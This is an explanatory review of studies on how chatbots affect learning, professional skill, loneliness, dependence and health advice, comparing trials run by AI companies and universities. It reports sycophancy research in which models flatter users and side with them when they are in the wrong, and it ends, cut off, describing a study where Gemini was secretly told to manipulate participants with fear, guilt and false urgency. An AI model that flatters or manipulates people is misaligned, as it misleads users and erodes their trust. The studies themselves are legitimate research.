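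Bastani and colleagues concluded that students used plain GPT-4 as a crutch. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, students who had AI help were also too optimistic about how much they had learned. A survey of the students would therefore have missed the problem.

The tutor's hints removed most of the harm, which is why the result is usually reported as good news. But students who used the tutor did more than twice as well in practice and no better in the exam, so a school that judged it by practice scores would have badly overrated it. The trial is strong evidence that AI can make practice less useful, but students took the exam after practising a small part of the course, so the result doesn't show what happens to someone who uses AI for a year.

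### Later trials in schools and universities

Contractor and Reyes got a different result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the students could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that difference could be due to chance. Nearly all the students (97%) returned for the second session.

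The researchers also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Students who mainly asked for explanations seemed to keep some of their advantage. Those who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays on the first day, but their advantage was gone a week later. This fits the Turkish result, but only about six students had ChatGPT write for them, and they chose to do so themselves.

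Time may also explain the different results. The Middlebury students had a fixed period and little else to do, so those with AI spent more of it reading. At home, students who finish early can stop. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the exam losses were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as much time on homework as other students scored the same.

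Across the 14 earlier trials, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. But some well-designed trials found no clear gain in learning. At the Technical University of Munich, programming students with AI did better on an exercise but learned no more than those without it. At the University of Nottingham, 572 students studied Esperanto for about half an hour, and those with ChatGPT did no better on the exam. In a Chinese high school, five weeks of AI feedback on physics homework made no clear difference to end-of-term exam scores.

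Small trials make the average effect less trustworthy. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated analysis of AI in mathematics teaching, includes a study of 60 people with an effect of 1.62 standard deviations and another of 86 people with an effect of −0.40. The much larger Turkish study has an effect of 0.03 when the analysis combines the plain and tutor versions. That combined figure is accurate but hides the difference between the two versions.

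One of the more encouraging results comes from a World Bank programme in Nigeria, in which teachers guided secondary school students through after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). After six weeks, the students were 0.31 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group on a test of English, AI and digital skills, and 0.23 ahead in English alone. Contractor and Reyes report a gain of 0.21 on the school's own exam, which is more convincing because nobody designed that exam around the programme. But the students also received extra guided lessons, so the chatbot may not account for all of the gain.

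The longest record comes from a company's data. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, a far longer period than any trial has covered. It compared problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems less suited to it, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. However, the researchers had to infer who was using AI, and other things may have changed over those years. Four of them also worked for McGraw Hill, an educational publisher that sells learning software and so has some interest in showing that free chatbots are a poor substitute.

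### Trials by AI companies

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports one of the less favourable results for AI assistance. In the experiment, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, although the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

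The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs, a skill that human overseers need to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin thought the comparison group learned more because it met more errors and had to fix them. In the AI group, the seven people who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while the four who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

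The quiz came in the same session as the tasks, so the experiment measures what people learned in an hour and provides little evidence about what happens to a programmer's existing skills. Shen and Tamkin preregistered the study and published notes on the screen recordings, so readers can check much of the work. But Anthropic was testing a general worry about AI with a competitor's model, and a bad result from that test is easier to publish than a finding that Claude harms its users.

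Google has run larger trials in schools, usually of AI that it designed for teaching. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, tested a model called LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 for seven weeks. When a student in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly connected them to a human tutor or to LearnLM. Human tutors checked every LearnLM message before the student saw it, and sent 76.4% of them with no changes or only tiny ones. Google DeepMind's own ethics committee reviewed the trial.

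After help from LearnLM, students got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The uncertainty range for the difference is −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so LearnLM may have been no better. Students could switch between the two kinds of tutoring from one session to the next, so the trial couldn't measure any effect that builds up over time. Google and Eedi acknowledged this, and Eedi wrote in a newsletter that the trial wasn't definitive proof that AI tutoring works.

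A second Google trial comes closer to measuring lasting benefit. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which Google wrote with its partner Fab AI, covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Their students scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on a final test taken without AI. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, says the trial took place in 12 schools with the education ministry's support. Google preregistered the trial, but Contractor and Reyes list only 1,423 students in the final analysis, about a fifth fewer than enrolled, which could bias the result if the missing students differed systematically from the rest.

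OpenAI has tested its study mode, a version of ChatGPT meant to teach rather than just give answers. TechDefused reports that more than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience or microeconomics either with study mode or with ordinary online resources. Study mode users scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but neuroscience students showed no similar gain.

OpenAI then announced a set of tools for measuring learning over longer periods, developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a group at Stanford. A randomized trial of the tools is under way. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. The worry is fair if the new measure replaces exams, but exams taken a few days after studying can't detect a slow loss of persistence or motivation. OpenAI wants to track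 both, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026).

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment by Bocconi University and OpenAI with more than 1,000 students. ChatGPT improved the quality of their assignments, but this is not a measure of learning, because it doesn't show what the students could do without ChatGPT.

| Trial | People | Length | Who ran and reported it | Result without AI |
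|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 Turkish students | Four 90-minute sessions | Mostly University of Pennsylvania researchers | 17% lower with plain GPT-4; about level with the tutor version |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 US undergraduates | One session, with another test a week later | Middlebury College | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |
| De Simone and colleagues | 759 Nigerian students | Six weeks | World Bank | +0.23 SD in English |
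| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | About an hour | Anthropic | 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | 165 UK students | Seven weeks | Google and Eedi | 5.5 points above human tutors, possibly by chance |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 students in Sierra Leone | Eight weeks | Google and Fab AI | +0.26 SD |

(SD = standard deviations.)

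The companies' classroom trials mostly tested AI that asks questions and gives hints, often with a teacher or tutor in charge. The Turkish trial suggests that this kind of AI is less likely to weaken learning. University researchers were more likely to test the plain chatbot that students use at home, where nobody stops them from asking for the answer.

### Do professionals lose skills they already have?

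The most cited evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres had started using AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without the AI, either in the three months before it was introduced or in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

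If the AI caused the drop, it is serious, because a missed adenoma can kill someone. But we can't tell from the study whether it did, because there was no comparison group of hospitals without AI, and anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients examined without AI after its arrival may also have differed from the earlier patients.

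Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill and just looked less carefully when the AI was off, because they were used to it pointing things out. That would hurt patients just as much, but a reminder might fix it faster than retraining. A better study would introduce the AI at different hospitals in a random order, then compare hospitals with and without it in the same months.

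Other work suggests that AI can also help professionals learn. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This is worrying if it holds elsewhere, because junior staff have the most to learn. However, Shen and Tamkin found lower quiz scores with AI at every level of programming experience.

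### People who won't work without AI

Measuring skill loss requires people to work without AI, and getting them to do so has become difficult. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem while studying programmers' speed. Its first trial, with data from early 2025, involved 16 experienced engineers, according to Fortune. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the engineers still believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

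METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR (2026) called the results an unreliable signal, mainly because of who took part and what they worked on.

More developers now refused to join, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some developers too. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. The people and tasks that AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate.

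These trials measured speed, not skill. Developers who refuse to work without AI can presumably still do so; one roughly compared it to walking across town after getting used to taxis. But the same refusals would ruin a study of deskilling, because the heaviest users, who may have lost the most skill, would be the most likely to refuse.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, assigned tasks, and a design in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. The all-or-nothing design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects it to put even more people off joining. Assigned tasks look more promising for studying skill, because a developer who refuses to give up AI for three months might still agree to a two-hour test without it if the test pays well.

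### Control groups that use AI anyway

People in comparison groups often use AI when researchers ask them not to. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens.

Suppose AI lowers exam scores by 8 points, and a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it as much as the AI group does. The comparison group's average falls by 2 points, so the measured difference is only 6. Cheating on the final test causes a different error by making people look more skilled than they are. At Middlebury, students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it cut the estimated gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules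 on the test a week later, which is another reason to include a delayed test.

In the Middlebury trial, two supervisors in every room kept the comparison group almost free of AI, but no researcher can supervise students that closely for a whole school year. Over 80% of the college's students already used AI before the trial, so a trial that lasts for months will mostly compare people who use AI a lot with people who use it somewhat less. That comparison can still show whether a school should provide or restrict a tool, though not how the same students would have done in a world without chatbots.

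The opposite problem is that some people don't use the AI they are given. About 30% of the Middlebury students who could use ChatGPT didn't. In another Eedi trial, which failed to show a benefit, only 33% of teachers were using the platform in class. A null result like that may be due more to teachers being busy than to the software not working.

Comparing people who choose for themselves how much to use AI does not show whether it weakens learning. Research in Estonia (2025) describes a University of Tartu study of 231 programming students under the headline that AI may hinder performance. But students who are already struggling may turn to AI more often, so AI use could be linked to low marks even if it did no harm.

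### Models that change before the results arrive

*LLAMA LIMA* dates the technology in the Turkish trial to 2023, although *PNAS* published the results in June 2025. By the time Google and Eedi reported their trial, Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini and was advising anyone repeating the work to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a company updates the model during a trial, researchers can't tell which version produced the result.

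*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes quick, repeated randomized trials and tries one on Medly, an AI tutor for school science exams in England. Such trials suit a school choosing software for next term, but even when repeated, they would miss slow losses of skill. A long trial of an old model may still be useful for studying those losses, because students could already hand their homework to the chatbots of 2023, and better chatbots make that easier.

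### Do schools and hospitals give universities an advantage?

Companies can also get access to schools, so that access is less of an advantage for universities than it seems. Google reached 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone through the government, and Eedi's software was already in hundreds of British secondary schools. The two largest trials in the table that ran for more than a month came from Google and the World Bank. A company that supplies a school's software can also collect results from normal lessons, without asking anyone to sit an extra test.

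Universities have a clearer advantage with their own students, because they set the exams. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a trial at a large North American university that taught programming students to use AI for learning. About six weeks later, the researchers tested them with a pencil-and-paper extra-credit question during the supervised final exam. Most students have a strong reason to attend a final, so this provided a delayed test without AI at almost no extra cost. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, built a study assistant for an econometrics course and tested it where students' grades were at stake. According to Contractor and Reyes, giving students written guidance on how to use it raised test scores by 0.22 standard deviations.

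Academics could follow undergraduates from first year to graduation, but they have rarely done so, and most of the university trials covered here ended within a few weeks. Undergraduates are also an unusual group to rely on, because they are young and used to exams, and many learned to study with AI from the start.

Hospitals keep records of how each doctor performed before the AI arrived, and those with university ties employ people who are used to running clinical trials. AI companies would find both harder to get. The Polish study depended on such performance records. But a hospital that introduces AI everywhere on the same day has no comparison group, and even skilled researchers can't create one afterwards.

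The longest trials will probably be joint ones. Eedi's *Launched* announces a 12-week trial of 1,525 students with Google DeepMind. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a larger trial of Eedi's tutor, with about 5,900 students over the 2026–27 school year. J-PAL is a research network based at MIT, and the AEA RCT Registry's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) lists a principal investigator from Harvard. Eedi supplies the software, while outside academics lead the evaluation and use a standard mathematics test that Eedi didn't write. Because the trial is publicly registered, people will know to ask for the results if nobody publishes them.

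## What do studies of ordinary users show about dependence and poor advice?

In one experiment, giving up AI assistants for two weeks made regular users slightly less lonely. In others, a few weeks of talking to a flattering or friendly chatbot made people slightly more attached to it. Heavy users report more emotional dependence than light users, but no experiment has shown that heavy use causes it. On medical questions, people using a chatbot have done far worse than the same chatbot alone. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly ran the best-known study of dependence, while universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran most of the others.

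### The OpenAI and MIT studies

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of OpenAI's usage data and a randomized trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab.

In the trial, volunteers got special ChatGPT accounts and agreed to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions: text only, a voice with a neutral and professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging one. They also randomly assigned each person one of three tasks: discussing a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory, discussing a practical one, such as budgeting, or talking about anything they liked. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people. The 981 people who finished exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot and answered questionnaires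 about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

The researchers found no significant effects of the version or the task on any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

That second finding is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned people to be heavy users. It is also weak, with a correlation of −0.22 between time spent on ChatGPT and change in socializing, so usage accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in that change. Some of the correlation may arise because socializing less leads people to use the chatbot more, since those who socialized less at the start went on to use it slightly more. OpenAI acknowledged on its website that these correlations were not causal.

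Phang and colleagues summarize the results more favourably for the voice versions, reporting that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for time spent. But this adjustment weakens the randomization, because the version can affect how much time people spend. For example, if an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking for an hour a day, while only very talkative people type for that long, then comparing the hour-a-day users in each group compares different kinds of people.

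Participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the beginning, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so their loneliness might have fallen anyway. More than 60% of the 2,539 people recruited didn't finish.

The usage analysis covered what people did when nobody had given them a task. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. No person read the conversations. OpenAI also surveyed over 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode for up to three months. Even most of these heavy users rarely or never showed any given sign, but a small number showed some of the signs in more than half of their conversations.

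A trial of 981 volunteers would include very few such people, so only OpenAI could have studied them in these numbers. But OpenAI couldn't tell from the logs why someone became more emotional with ChatGPT over time. They might have liked its manner or been going through a divorce. OpenAI didn't know most users' gender or how often they saw their friends. The trial's researchers could ask participants about all of this, and could change the chatbot's personality and see what happened.

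OpenAI could technically have tested the engaging voice on its ordinary users. Phang and colleagues rejected this, arguing that people should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose whether to join. A commercial review board approved the trial, and participants explicitly agreed to let the researchers analyse their individual data.

### What happens when people stop using AI

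Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon later ran the comparison that OpenAI and MIT had left out. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports their experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users. They asked 306 people, chosen at random, to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

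Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, which is equivalent to moving a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

The fourteen-day group also reported seeing people in person more often and feeling better supported. In daily surveys, they reported more social interactions than the other group. The average difference in time spent socializing was not statistically significant, but it grew over the two weeks. Working time, mood and general well-being didn't change detectably.

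These people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers suggest that giving it up could still make them less lonely because people who can't ask a chatbot for a recipe may ask their mother instead. Only about 8% of the written answers described doing this, and 42% described little or no change in the participants' social lives.

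The result fits some other recent experiments. Fortune (2026) reports a four-week study of 12,365 French adults by CESifo, a research network based in Munich, in which talking to chatbots left people lonelier. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that new students at the University of British Columbia who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks became about 9% less lonely, a better result than for those who talked to a chatbot.

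But the effect in the deactivation experiment is small, and its exact size is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues recruited only enough people to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. Uneven dropout may also have biased the result, since about 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

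The most serious problem is that participants knew whether they had given up AI. Someone who has spent two weeks without ChatGPT may expect to feel more connected to people and answer accordingly. Asking the comparison group to abstain for a day was meant to reduce this problem, but a day is a much smaller sacrifice than two weeks. The follow-up also gives some reason to doubt self-reports. The fourteen-day group said they were now using AI much less than the comparison group, but records from the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference.

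### Why a company is unlikely to run this experiment

An AI company that locked its customers out for two weeks would lose business, and some customers might learn to manage without the product. It also couldn't stop them from switching to a competitor. The company could avoid both problems by paying volunteers to install a blocker, as the universities did, so the main obstacle is that it has little reason to want the answer.

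A company's unwelcome findings can also be used against it in court. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to court filings by US school districts that are suing Meta, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts allege that Meta then shut the research down (Reuters, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, 2025) rather than publish the findings or study the question further (Carrier Management, 2025).

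Meta disputes this. LegalReader quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone as saying that the study was a pilot to see whether the researchers could overcome participants' expectations about quitting, and that it ended because they couldn't. His objection about expectations is scientifically reasonable and also applies to the AI experiment, but it is a better reason to publish a result with a warning than to withhold it.

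Companies sometimes run such studies. Meta worked with academics on a large experiment in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election, and the results were published. An AI company could do the same, especially if the academics had the right to publish whatever they found.

### Flattering chatbots

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they don't deserve it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

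In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which was randomly set to flatter them or not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. The version of the paper published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

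The measured effect of flattery depends on what researchers compare it with. A chatbot that never flatters may also make people think about the other person's side, so some of the difference could come from its good advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, therefore used a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more than one with the neutral chatbot did.

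In their main experiment, which lasted three weeks, researchers from Oxford, Stanford and AISI randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The flattered group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent about as much time with other people, so flattery seems to have changed how they felt about their social lives more than how much they socialized. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

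This is a problem for companies that use customer ratings to improve their chatbots. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They chose it mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

### Chatbots that act like friends

Researchers at Oxford and AISI tested whether people become attached to a chatbot that acts like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal calculations of Llama, an open model from Meta, to make it warmer or colder by precise amounts. At its warmest, it joked, claimed to have feelings and described its supposed life. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five warmth settings and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes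 every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People with warm versions were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month. So they became more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest were less appealing.

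Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the final questions a month later. The researchers found no clear benefit to psychological or social health from four weeks of use. A much smaller share of people dropped out than in the OpenAI and MIT trial, and 89% of the four-week group finished.

The pattern suggests that companies can't rely on ratings from a single conversation, because a friendly chatbot appeals to people most at first. The research also shows that outsiders can study companionship without a company's help if they have an open model. But they can't be sure people would respond the same way to ChatGPT, which remembers more about its users' lives and is also useful at work.

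### Poor medical advice

A chatbot can fail to help people even when it is able to give the right answer. In an Oxford-led study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

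The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using those models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the comparison group. The chatbot users often left out important symptoms, and when the chatbot mentioned the right condition, they didn't always pick it out from the other suggestions.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but a higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show that. The researchers also tried using AI models to play the patients, which is cheaper than recruiting people, but the simulated results didn't predict how real people would do.

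People may also accept advice that is plainly wrong. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots (2025)* tested chatbots on ASHAs, community health workers in India. Even in clear-cut cases, the workers followed 58.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 84.7% of the right ones. A chatbot presented as a friendly colleague encouraged uncritical acceptance. When the chatbot was presented as the health department, the workers followed only 9.1% of the wrong answers, partly because its interface slowed them down. But they liked it less, so a company that chose between the two based on user preference would probably pick the more dangerous one.

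### Who asked which questions

The OpenAI and MIT trial compared versions of ChatGPT with each other, which helps a company decide how its voice mode should behave. Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with not using it, which matters more to a parent or a regulator. Without a no-chatbot group, the OpenAI and MIT trial couldn't show whether ChatGPT itself was making people lonelier. The researchers listed the missing group among the things they would change, so they may not have thought of it in time.

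The researchers also measured dependence differently. OpenAI and MIT used a questionnaire about emotional dependence, and Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they felt when conversations ended. Cheng and colleagues use "dependence" in their title, but their evidence for it is largely people's trust in the chatbot and willingness to use it again, measured after one session. People might report the same about a good service they don't depend on. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether chatbot use eventually ends friendships or marriages.

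OpenAI did publish unwelcome results, including the finding that its heaviest users tended to fare worst, which is evidence against the idea that companies bury everything awkward. However, a correlation is less damaging to a company than a randomized result, because the company can truthfully say that its product may not be the cause. Outsiders also can't tell what other studies OpenAI has run. The public learned about Meta's Project Mercury only through a lawsuit, five years later.

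Academics, by contrast, are tempted to emphasize harm, since a study that finds harm is more likely to get attention than one that finds nothing. Zhao and colleagues put loneliness in their title. Their paper also reports no effect on mood or well-being, but the abstract leaves this out. They preregistered the experiment and disclosed that they later changed the main statistical analysis. Readers can therefore compare the paper with the original plan, which they usually can't do with a company's internal pilot.

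## Do universities reach more varied participants, and do findings hold across countries?

Universities could reach more varied participants than AI companies, but their published research suggests they seldom do. Google researchers have run two of the broadest experiments on how people in different countries respond to chatbots. Both found differences between countries, but neither is well suited to showing what causes them. University and company researchers also recruit many of their participants from the same online panels, where AI can now fill in a survey convincingly.

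### The WEIRD problem

In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan criticised their field for drawing conclusions about all of humanity from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) samples. *WEIRD ICWSM* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) reports that the three psychologists put the share of participants from WEIRD societies at 96%, although those societies hold only 12% of the world's population. Their critique was originally about university research, since psychologists could recruit American undergraduates on campus, and these students were often outliers compared with people elsewhere.

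Researchers who test a chatbot's safety only on Americans might never think to ask whether relatives use the participants' phones. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, refusing to let them may be socially unacceptable, particularly for women. A chatbot that remembers what its user confided last week is riskier in a household where relatives use each other's phones than in one where everybody has a locked phone.

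Some findings do hold everywhere, but researchers can't tell which ones until they have tested them in several places.

### How Western is the research?

CHI is the leading academic conference on how people use computers. In *How WEIRD is CHI?*, Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) examined its papers from 2016 to 2020 and found that 73% of participant samples came from Western countries. No samples came from 102 of the world's 195 countries. The non-Western share rose from 16% to 30% over the period, partly because more researchers studied people online in several countries at once.

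Over 80% of the papers included participants from a country where one of the authors worked. About 70% of participants were attending university or had attended, although only a quarter of the papers gave enough detail to check. Both figures weaken the claim that universities recruit varied participants. Linxen and colleagues could identify the participants' country in only 1,076 of the 2,768 papers that studied people.

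Two later audits used similar methods. One of them, *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), examined 128 papers from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It found that 84% used only Western participants and 63% used only Americans. But 70% of the papers relied entirely on ready-made datasets, such as American income and criminal records, so these percentages mostly reflect which data are easy to download.

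At ICWSM, a conference on social media research, Septiandri and colleagues found that only 37% of 420 papers from the same years were exclusively Western. That low share depends on how they treated the 181 papers in which the country was unclear. They assumed that the users lived wherever the platform was popular, which makes nearly any study of Twitter count as international. Without those papers, the share would be about two-thirds, assuming that none of them counted as exclusively Western.

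Like McKee's audit of ethics reporting, these audits sort papers by conference, not by employer, so they can't show whether universities do better than companies. They also stop in 2022, before most research on modern chatbots. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in humanlike robots and other artificial agents, is more recent but narrower. Sixteen of its studies had American participants, 15 took place in Europe and 12 in Asia. It lists no countries in Africa or Latin America.

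### Google's experiments in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run at Google Research with 3,500 people. The experiments tested whether a humanlike chatbot makes people anthropomorphize it (attribute human qualities to it), and whether people then trust it too much.

In the first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes, on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. But when the researchers asked an open question about what made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants talked about how the conversation flowed and how fast the replies came. The 75% figure may therefore partly result from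 asking people to rate consciousness at all.

People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's humanlikeness 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The gap is large, but the researchers grouped the countries after seeing the results. Some of the gap may also exist because people in different countries use rating scales differently.

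The second experiment had 2,400 participants, 400 in each of six countries. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's design and its sociability. The humanlike design had a name, a human emoji, an informal style and uneven response times. Sociability meant how warm the chatbot was and whether it asked friendly follow-up questions. Participants then played a game for money in which they could send the chatbot up to 100 points. The amount they sent tripled, and the chatbot decided how much to give back, so sending more points showed more trust.

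Across all countries, the most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher than the least humanlike one on the five-point humanlikeness scale. People also sent it more messages (by 0.25 standard deviations), but they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to both versions.

The results varied by country. In Brazil, humanlike versions made people more eager to use the chatbot again, more inclined to see it as a friend and, by their own account, more trusting. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but no extra warmth had the opposite effect on all three.

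The evidence for these country results is much weaker than for the overall ones. Each version had only about 100 people per country, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.40 standard deviations but not one of 0.25, the size of the overall effect on messages. The researchers also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If humanlike design had no effect, about five of those would still be statistically significant at the usual threshold by chance.

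Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call their country results exploratory, but in their summary they state more boldly that humanlike design reliably increased anthropomorphism in all the countries sampled. The effect on the main rating, however, was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. They also argue against blanket restrictions on humanlike AI, a position that would benefit a company that sells chatbots. The study's short chats about cooking are a poor test of whether people will trust a humanlike chatbot with their savings or their health.

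The researchers published their data, including the conversations, so others can check the analysis. They meant to preregister the second experiment, but an upload problem prevented it.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people on public policy, money and health. Their nine experiments had 3,749 participants in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The company's own ethics committee supervised the experiments.

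Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on which of two investment funds to choose. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the subject with the AI, which was secretly trying to push them in one direction. The researchers told the AI to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency with half of these people. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

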